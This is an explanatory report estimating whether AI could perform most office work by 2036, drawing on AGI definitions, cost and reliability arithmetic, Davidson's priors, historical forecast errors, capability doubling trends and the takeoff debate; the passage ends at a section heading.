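# Could general-purpose AI do most office work within ten years? Trends, limits and the case for gradual change

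## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that can do the wide range of mental work that people do, rather than one job such as playing chess or filtering spam. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and researchers have argued ever since about what would count. A fairly modest version of the idea concerns office work. A large part of the workforce in rich countries sits at a computer reading messages, keeping records, writing documents, checking figures and deciding what to do about odd cases. The first question is whether an AI system able to do most of that work could exist by the end of 2036. The second is how far to lower the estimate given that technologies have often arrived later than their promoters expected and then spread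 slowly.

### How current systems work

Most of these systems start as a language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of human writing. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the settings slightly to make the right answer more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that with more compute and more training tasks, systems get predictably better at nearly every cognitive skill researchers can measure. This pattern is why developers pay for ever larger training runs.

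After this stage, a model can continue text, which is only loosely related to doing what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Because this method needs a score, it works most easily on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as code that comes with tests. It is harder to use for tasks without such a check, such as writing a tactful email to an angry supplier.

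Developers can also use more computing power when a model is run. The model may write out pages of working before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best one, so each answer costs more. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a code editor. The model outputs an action ("open this spreadsheet"), ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the tools. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because the intelligence that testers credit to a model then depends on the software around it. This hardly matters to an employer, who buys the whole system.

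By default, a model's settings do not change when a customer uses it. The software can save notes and load them into the next session, but the model does not improve at a job in the way a new recruit does over six months. It lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience on the job without a new training run by the developer. Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has listed continual learning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

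### Four tests

In this report, AGI means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work a trained office employee does at a computer. Several parts of this definition are vague, and four tests make it more precise.

The first part of the definition is range. "Most" should mean most of the working hours across office jobs in general, so an AI that programs superbly but cannot handle a payroll query would not qualify. The definition also needs a date for the work it covers. ParrotRobot, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for the work people do at the time of the claim, because otherwise ordinary software could slowly automate half of today's tasks and meet the definition without any remarkable advance. This is a fair worry, but people move to whatever work machines cannot yet do, so "most of what people do now" may stay out of reach almost by definition. A fixed list of tasks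 as they stand in 2026 is the better choice, provided that another part of the definition rules out a collection of separate programs, as the learning test described below does.

The quality test compares the system with a trained employee. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets its equivalent threshold at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues instead propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The median member of that group cannot reconcile a supplier's account, so a system could do this better than most of them and still be useless to a finance department.

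The system must also be able to learn a particular job, which a collection of separate programs cannot do. Every job depends on facts that no training text contains, such as which codes the firm uses, who approves what, and which customers pay late but always pay. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks, and to know when to ask a person for help, as a prerequisite for generality.

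The last test is cost below a wage. The relevant figure is the cost of a usable piece of work, which includes failed attempts and the time of whoever checks the output. Suppose that one attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, and a fraction *p* of attempts pass. If each retry has the same chance as the last, a usable piece costs (*c* + *k*) / *p* on average. Let an attempt cost $2 and a check $5, with half the attempts good. The usable piece costs $14, against $20 for an employee who takes half an hour at $40 an hour. Halving the price of an attempt brings the figure down only to $12. Raising the success rate to 95% brings it to about $7.40. (The real gain from reliability is probably larger, since a system that has failed a task once will often fail it again in the same way, and then the employee does it after all.)

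Range, quality and learning together settle whether AGI exists. Cost settles whether anyone would buy it.

### An employee's week

Why insist on learning, if the system already does the tasks? Consider an invented accounts employee at a wholesale firm, with a 40-hour week.

| Task | Hours | What a self-contained test covers | What the post adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices and match them to orders | 12 | Spotting a mismatch between two documents | Knowing which mismatches are normal for this supplier |
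| Reconcile bank and supplier accounts | 7 | Explaining the gap between two lists | Discovering that a salesperson agreed a discount by phone |
| Prepare the payment run | 4 | Building the file from approved invoices | Noticing that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday, and ringing up |
| Chase queries by email | 8 | Drafting a polite message | Pursuing one person for three weeks without a quarrel |
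| Update managers' spreadsheets | 5 | Filling in a sheet from clean data | Knowing which figure the finance director distrusts |
| Exceptions, interruptions, a new software system | 4 | Very little | Nearly everything |

Suppose a system passes the self-contained version of every task except the last. Those tasks take up 36 of the week's 40 hours, or 90%, but passing them does not show that the firm now needs only a tenth of an employee.

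If there are 300 invoices a week and the system gets 98% right, six are wrong, and nobody knows which six. Checking them all at a minute each takes five hours, which cuts the saving from twelve hours to seven. Errors also affect later tasks. An invoice entered under the wrong code causes a problem in the reconciliation and perhaps a wrong payment. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, all five are right only about 77% of the time. The remaining four hours of work still need a person, who handles the exceptions well largely because they have done the routine work. This work is a bottleneck task, meaning one that still needs people and so limits the gain from automating the rest. A firm with one such employee still needs that employee, while a firm with ten might combine the remaining 40 hours into a single post, before counting any checking. The same system, with the same test results,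 would then remove no posts in the first firm and up to nine in the second.

The fair standard for the system is a trained employee working under the usual checks, not perfection. Clerks miscode invoices too, which is why firms want a second signature on the payment run.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a similar real case. An employee of the research organisation gave three work tasks to the AI agents available in February 2026. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but its forecasts differed widely from the original's. Another agent wrote an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that the employee preferred to start over. The third task was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems,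 which takes a person about two hours of tedious work. The better of two agents copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

Newer models may well do all of this, and one person's verdict on three tasks is thin evidence about other jobs. The employee's reasoning about what success would mean is more durable. Even when agents can do all three tasks, the employee expects to move on to other work and meet a new bottleneck there. If a model writes better podcast questions than the staff do, for example, the scarce skill becomes asking a good follow-up mid-conversation. People rarely know what such bottlenecks are until they meet them, so forecasts that treat a job as "just doing Y" tend to predict automation too early. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* makes the related point that tests of remote work can leave out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge and context,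 which account for most of the right-hand column of the table.

### Other definitions, easier and harder

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that, in his personal view, "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. On some definitions they are plainly right. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models already qualified, because generality was what mattered and the models could discuss almost anything. Morris and colleagues reply that generality without reliable performance is not enough. For office work this must be correct, because an employer cannot use a clerk who gives an answer on every invoice but is often wrong.

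Their own scheme grades systems by performance and breadth. A general system is "Emerging" if it matches or somewhat beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Competent AGI is very close to the definition used here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the scheme needs to explain in more detail how percentiles correspond to levels, and that it has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

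Definitions based on mental faculties are harder to relate to office work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten domains drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, though theirs differ somewhat. A system with one serious weakness, say in social cognition, could fail such a test and still do most of an accounts job, while another could pass and then do poorly in a real office. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests are no substitute for trials in the workflows where a system will operate.

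A "drop-in remote worker" is slightly harder to achieve than AGI as defined here. The term comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. The employer gives the system an account and a manager, as it would any new remote employee, and changes nothing else. A system that could do most office work only after the firm had tidied its records and rewritten its procedures would count as AGI but not as a drop-in remote worker.

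OpenAI's 2018 charter set a higher bar: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would have to do better than humans rather than match them, and much valuable work is physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robots, since it closed its robotics division in 2021, but they still place this definition at their Exceptional level. OpenAI has elsewhere used an even vaguer phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". The forecasting group AI Futures Project has a milestone called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the newsletter thezvi describes as AI that could automate all white-collar work. That is much harder than automating most of it, because the last few tasks may be especially hard to automate.

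Amodei's "powerful AI" is even harder to achieve. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every interface available to a remote worker, carries out tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. An accounts department does not need a system this capable. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require an AI to be better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

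The broadest definitions include physical work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has proposed five tests, one of which is to cook competently in any kitchen. The economics chapter *We Won't Be Missed* assumes that computing can perform all economically valuable work, which includes plumbing and nursing.

The ordering matters when interpreting forecasts. Anyone who expects powerful AI by a given year should also expect AGI in the office-work sense by then. But someone who thinks robot cooks are forty years away could still expect AI to handle office work, such as processing invoices, much sooner.

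### Three events and one deadline

Even with the definition fixed, "when will AI do office work?" has three answers, one for each of three events. The first is capability, when a system exists somewhere that passes the tests of range, quality and learning. The second is affordable deployment, when such a system is cheap and reliable enough for ordinary employers to buy. The third is economy-wide change, when firms have reorganised around it and the effects show in employment and output. Diffusion, the process that leads to this third event, is the spread of a technology through firms together with the changes in work that make it profitable.

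Morris and colleagues tie their definition to the first event alone, because requiring actual deployment would bring in legal and social hurdles unrelated to what the system can do. Economists who want to know about wages need the other two. *GATE* (2025), the model behind the website in the Epoch test, has separate modules for AI development and task automation, and traces their effects through to economic outcomes. Broad ability alone is not enough for a technology to change a whole society. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists what else economists look for: the technology must keep improving, reach most of the economy and give rise to complementary inventions. If remote work becomes nearly free while warehouses still need workers, the size of the overall change also depends on how readily remote work can replace physical work.

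"Within a decade" means by 31 December 2036. The deadline applies to each event separately, and each event needs its own probability. The order is fixed, however, because economy-wide change of this kind requires a system that can do the work.

### What "gradual change" can mean

People who expect AI to bring gradual change often run together claims that need quite different evidence.

Ambitious technologies seldom arrive in any particular decade, even when their promoters say they will. The estimated probability that AI will be able to do most office work within ten years should therefore start low and rise only with evidence about AI in particular.

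Another is that capabilities improve smoothly, in small steps without sudden leaps. Smooth progress can still be fast, and how long it takes depends on the rate of improvement and the distance left to cover. A quantity that doubles every year never jumps, but after ten years it is about a thousand times larger. Amodei describes the growth of AI's abilities as smooth, and he thinks powerful AI may be very near.

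The third claim is that economies absorb inventions slowly, because firms must change contracts, software, training and habits. Slow absorption would delay deployment and, most of all, economy-wide change, but it need not delay the first capable system. To conclude that AGI will arrive late, a sceptic needs a further argument, most obviously one about investment. If offices are slow to buy, developers earn less and may have to cut back on the training runs that would have produced the next system. That argument deserves consideration, but the history of slow adoption is not enough to establish it.

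## What the historical record says about the chance of arrival within ten years

Someone who knew nothing about today's AI systems could still estimate the probability that AGI will exist by the end of 2036. That estimate is a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and is told once a year only how large the research effort is and whether anyone has built AGI. What probability should this person give in 2026 to AGI arriving within the next ten years?

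The question concerns capability alone, not adoption, which was slow for electricity and computers.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset. The probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). This equals the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

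For AI, each year counts as a trial that either produces AGI or fails to. Historians usually date the field to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 there have been seventy failures. Adding the two imaginary trials gives one success in 72 trials, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The probability that all ten years fail is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

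This figure is too high. Before the first trial, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody should have believed that in 1956, since ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The result also depends on how long a trial is, which is an arbitrary choice. With two-year trials the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

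### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps the series of trials and replaces the 50% with a number that has some basis in history. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. Its most important input is the first-trial probability, *p*, which is the chance of success a reasonable person would have given the very first year of effort. After *n* years without success, the chance of arrival within the next *k* years is

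*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1/*p* − 1).

Setting *p* = 1/2 gives Laplace's answer again. For the ten years from the end of 2026, with *n* = 70 and *k* = 10, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 5.6% chance of success (10/179), and 1/300 gives 2.6% (10/379). A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort and an even chance within 299 years.

The formula also shows how little the seventy failures contribute to a low estimate. If the field had started this year, with *n* = 0 and *p* = 1/300, the ten-year chance would be 3.2%, and seventy years of failure lower it only to 2.6%. With *p* = 1/2, the same failures lower it from 91% to 12%. The failures greatly reduce the estimate only for someone who expected quick success. Someone who puts the chance at 1% therefore can't justify that figure by pointing to the lack of success since 1956. Most of the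 pessimism must come from a starting assumption that the work would take many centuries.

Two further inputs matter less. One is how firmly to hold the initial estimate, which the formula above sets by assuming one imaginary success. If we assume less than one, each failure lowers the estimate faster. If *p* is 1/100, fifty failures reduce the chance for the following year to 1/150 with one imaginary success, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the larger drop is unreasonable, because someone who gave each year a 1% chance would not be very surprised by fifty failures. He prefers to assume between half and one imaginary success, and at *p* = 1/300 the choice within that range hardly changes the result.

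The other input is the starting date. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives a 3.0% chance for the next ten years at *p* = 1/300. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to save themselves work. Davidson weights each year by its technical progress, because a year in ancient Egypt saw far less of it than a year in the 1990s. The whole period before 1956 then amounts to about 139 modern years, and the ten-year chance is 1.9%. Counting all the years equally would make it close to 0.1%.

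### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson bases the most important number, which is also the hardest to estimate, on four reference classes, each a set of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. The last column of the table below gives the result of applying the formula to his values.

| Reference class | Basis for the estimate | First-trial probability | Chance of arrival, 2027–2036 |
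|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | Cautious: 25% chance in a century. Optimistic: 50% in fifty years | 1/300 to 1/50 | 2.6% to 7.8% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, with an allowance for faster progress in modern times | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
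| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considers the first class the most informative. He lists eleven major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The list leaves out fields that never achieved their aim, so the median may make AGI seem nearer than it is, and his cautious figure is meant to allow for this. The class of technologies under development in 2020 serves as a check. A method that gave every ambitious project a good chance would predict several technological revolutions per decade, far more than have occurred. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least.

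He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central estimate, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak. On the calendar-year count, that range gives a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of arrival in the coming decade.

His target is also harder than the one here, since it requires a program or set of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. AI should be able to do most office work before then, so the prior for that should be somewhat higher. The reference classes are too coarse to show how much a modest change in the goal matters, so the size of the increase is a matter of judgement.

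### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a poor measure of how much research has been done. The field had a handful of researchers in 1956, while 22,400 researchers published work in 2019. If success depends on the amount of research, a recent year should count for more than an early one.

Davidson therefore defines a trial differently, as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI requires, and because research tends to bring diminishing returns. He sets the first-trial probability so that the result matches the calendar-year estimate for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades. One year of growth at that rate contains as many 1% steps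 as two and a half years at 4.3%, so the past seventy years count as about 174 years and the next ten as about 25. At *p* = 1/300 the formula gives 5%, roughly double the calendar-year figure.

Faster growth in the field raises the estimated chance only up to a limit, because it increases the number of past failures as well as the number of future trials. If growth is steady, the chance of arrival in the next ten years can't exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, however fast the field expands.

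This limit can be exceeded if progress is measured by training compute, which need not grow steadily. Davidson counts 1% increases in the largest amount of compute used to train one system. He estimated that this amount grew by almost eighteen powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, eleven from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending. For 2020 to 2036, he expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper and the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $5 million to between $100 million and $100 billion. At the top of that range, about a quarter of all the growth from 1956 to 2036 would happen in the last sixteen years, so the limit would also rise to about a quarter.

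The compute count also makes a late starting date more plausible. Suppose AGI was out of reach until a training run could use as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, on the grounds that developers would need at least that much to test such a system. Then most of the early failures carry no information. Davidson gives late starts half the weight in his central estimate for compute. These are his results for arrival by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

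| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the counts, he gives each an initial weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version that implied AGI would probably arrive before 2020, since it did not. His central estimate is 8%, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the central estimate falls to 4.6%.

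That last figure best fits the question as asked in 2026, and it roughly agrees with the 5% from counting researchers, so about 5% is a sensible starting point. This estimate depends on 2020 forecasts of spending and research growth. Anyone who believes that compute drives progress, or that the early decades hardly count, has good reason to choose a higher figure.

### What failed predictions prove

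Early researchers were often far more confident than this. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 machines could not run an accounts department. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) include the Dartmouth conference among the five predictions they examine in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

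*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 95 dated predictions, taken from a database reaching back to the 1950s, and reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data did not support the popular joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death.

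Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. In a recount that Grace published, Armstrong found that 36% of all predictions still fell 10 to 25 years ahead, but the share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers.

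So the clustering is real, though weaker than its reputation suggests. There are also good reasons to expect forecasts of AGI to be poor. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets such feedback when predicting the arrival of a machine that has never existed. They add that people are fairly good at predicting how long a known quantity of work will take and very bad at predicting new insights. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since the nineteenth century. A forecast that faster computers will lead to AGI therefore needs a separate argument that no new insight is required.

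Counting the failed forecasts as evidence against arrival by 2036, in addition to the seventy years without AGI, counts the same fact twice. Until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130. Someone who already knows that AGI had not arrived by 1985 learns nothing more about 2036 from Simon's mistake.

The record does reduce the weight that the next confident forecast deserves. If, to use invented numbers, 40% of forecasters say "within twenty years" when it is true and 36% say it when it is false, hearing one of them say it should move a 5% estimate to about 5.5%. Published forecasts may also be a poor guide to what the field believed. A 1970s survey of computer scientists suggests that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

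### Objections to the method

One objection is that the choice of reference class decides the result. Davidson's reviewers proposed several alternatives, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Grouping AGI with alchemy gives a probability near zero. Davidson replies that alchemy had no comparable modern research field behind it, and that the human brain already shows general intelligence to be possible. His reply seems right, but it still leaves much to judgment, though within limits. Lowering the ten-year chance to 0.3% on the calendar-year count requires a first-trial probability of about 1/3000, which implies a 3% chance of success in a century of serious effort. The record of physics, chemistry and medicine makes such a low chance hard to defend.

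Some critics object to treating research as a series of trials. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the framework, calls the approach useless because no clear event counts as a "first trial" with a sensible probability. Research doesn't, in fact, consist of separate yearly trials. Davidson replies that one can drop the trials and read the formula as a direct statement of uncertainty about how much time or effort AGI requires. He expects other reasonable ways of expressing that uncertainty to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

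A more serious difficulty is that AGI may need several separate breakthroughs. Under Laplace's rule, one unsolved problem had a 20% chance of being solved between 2020 and 2036, so three independent ones had only a 0.8% chance of all being solved. But this assumes we know that three remain and can't learn anything about the others from progress on one. If a single training method could solve all three, their solution dates would be correlated and multiplying the chances would be a mistake. When Davidson splits AGI into two parts, leaves open how many remain unsolved, and keeps the chance of success in the first century at 25%, his estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. This is because both parts were very unlikely to be completed in the early years, so more of the probability falls later.

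The calendar-year rule also ignores visible progress. It gives the same 2.6% to a field that has produced nothing in seventy years as to one whose programs already do part of the job. Davidson excludes such evidence on purpose, because a prior is a starting point that later evidence should change. In 2021 he thought the state of the technology made arrival within a few years less likely than his formula implied, but present trends may now justify raising the estimate. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If AGI arriving by 2036 would make the evidence four times as likely as it would otherwise be, the probability rises to about 17%. Reaching 50% would take evidence nineteen times as likely. The evidence has to be new, so someone who has already counted the growth of compute as extra trials can't count it again to raise the estimate.

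## How quickly a gradual trend can pass through the human range

Only evidence about AI itself can move the estimate far from its 5% starting point, and much of that evidence consists of trends that have risen without sudden jumps. Arithmetic can help estimate how soon such a trend could reach the level of a trained employee.

### Ten doublings

Suppose the best system can handle office tasks that take a person ten minutes, and an employer wants one that can handle a month-long project. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,000 minutes, so the length of task the system can handle must grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. Researchers have measured doubling times of roughly four to seven months for the length of software task that AI can complete. Ten doublings would take 70 months, or just under six years, at the slower rate and 40 months at the faster one. Even at the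 faster rate, the length would grow by about 19% a month, without a sudden jump.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months needs *d* × log₂(*R*) months to grow by a factor of *R*. Because of the logarithm, a larger *R* adds relatively little time. If the employer's projects turned out to be ten times longer, the trend would need 3.3 more doublings, which would take 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. By contrast, an error in the doubling time changes the whole period proportionally. If each doubling takes two years, the thousandfold improvement takes twenty years and is reached a decade after the end of 2036.

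The doubling time may also change. As thezvi points out, small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can shift dates dramatically. The table shows how many months ten doublings take when each one is shorter or longer than the last by a fixed percentage.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
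| 20% shorter | 18 | 31 |
| 10% shorter | 26 | 46 |
| The same | 40 | 70 |
| 10% longer | 64 | 112 |
| 20% longer | 104 | 182 |

The deadline is 120 months from the end of 2026, and only the last entry in the right-hand column falls after it. This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, since the thousandfold gap is invented and the trend could stop. But a sceptic who accepts the trend and still expects AGI after 2036 has to explain what will slow it down, or why the gap is much wider than a thousandfold.

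### The dispute over takeoff

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff at length in 2008.

Yudkowsky expected a jump in AI ability, partly because of human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and follow much the same plan, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. He thought this showed that a modest change in design can enormously increase what a mind can achieve. He also argued that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and he compared this feedback to a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies away if each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows exponentially if it triggers slightly more. An engineer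 can move the reactor from one state to the other by sliding a control rod a few centimetres.

Hanson thought that minds and economies get most of their power from a huge stock of specialised knowledge and tools, which grows through many small improvements and only rarely through a single insight that transforms everything. Firms also copy and trade with each other, so one project would struggle to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Even so, he thought change could be fast. He had studied the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, each of which greatly shortened the time the world economy took to double. He suggested that another shift of similar size could cut the doubling time from about fifteen years to a month or less.

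The smooth progress of recent years is weaker evidence for Hanson's view than it looks, because people who expect a jump mostly expect it after AI can do AI research without human help. Still, some of them admit that the smoothness has mildly surprised them, and Hanson's picture of many contributors fits the way AI has developed so far. The outcome of the dispute matters less for office work by 2036 than one would think, because an AI capable of most office work could arrive before any takeoff begins.

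### Christiano's slow takeoff, and his view now

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, made the dispute measurable in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output finishes doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%. It has more than doubled before the final year, so the takeoff is slow. If the first four figures are instead 3%, 4%, 5% and 10%, output has grown by only 24% before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is fast.

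"Slow takeoff" is an odd name for Christiano's first case, which would be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy and would be followed by even faster growth. Doubling output in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years, and it grew at only about 5% even in the boom after the Second World War. China's economy took around seven years to double at its fastest sustained pace, and it could adopt technology that richer countries already had.

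Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff brings AI's effects forward, because weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, saying that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he did, counting from the present. Both can be right, since Christiano was counting back from the arrival of very powerful AI and Yudkowsky was counting forward from 2021. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are very unclear concepts, and this exchange illustrates the confusion they cause. Christiano's definition also cannot date the first capable system, because it measures economy-wide change, which comes after capability and affordable deployment.

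Christiano now expects much shorter timelines than the word "slow" suggests. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out the case he made in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, including the claim that capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds in the second lecture, up from 50% two months earlier, but said that the data behind the figure deserved little confidence. A few days later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers did not slow down.

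He reasons partly by analogy with mathematics. He believes that AI produced more mathematical progress in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he concedes machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power. That is a large concession, because a proof can be confirmed without an expensive experiment. He also told the audience that progress must slow eventually, but that there was no evidence it would slow within four years.

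Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that Christiano's view of takeoff has changed little since 2016 apart from the timing, and his 2018 essay had already called an explosion of machine intelligence very likely. But the timing makes it harder for a takeoff to count as slow under the old definition, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles within one. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. Slow construction of factories and robots could still delay the one-year doubling long enough for the takeoff to count as slow.

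Other researchers now disagree mainly about probabilities. Patel, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil, and was surprised by how much they agreed. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Several forecasters have moved towards Kokotajlo's view because of recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz describes one piece of this evidence, an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before.

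### Jumps in past technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly forty technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If bridge spans had been growing by a metre a year and a new bridge beat the record by 150 metres, that was a jump of 150 years. AI Impacts classed jumps of more than a century as large and found ten events that clearly met this threshold on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the George Washington Bridge in 1931, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new superconducting material in 1987.

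Ten is more than a firm believer in gradual progress might expect. But the group looked for trends where people suspected a jump, so the share of all technologies with such jumps is probably much lower. Several of the ten also involved replacing one physical principle with another, as when electrical signals replaced letters carried by ship. A new training method might do something similar for AI, but past cases are no reason to count on it.

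The count also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. For example, a quantity that had been growing at 3% a year might jump tenfold. If its growth would otherwise have continued to compound, the jump equals 78 years of progress at the earlier rate, which falls short of the threshold. If it would have kept rising by the same fixed amount each year, the jump equals 300 years.

### From beginner to champion

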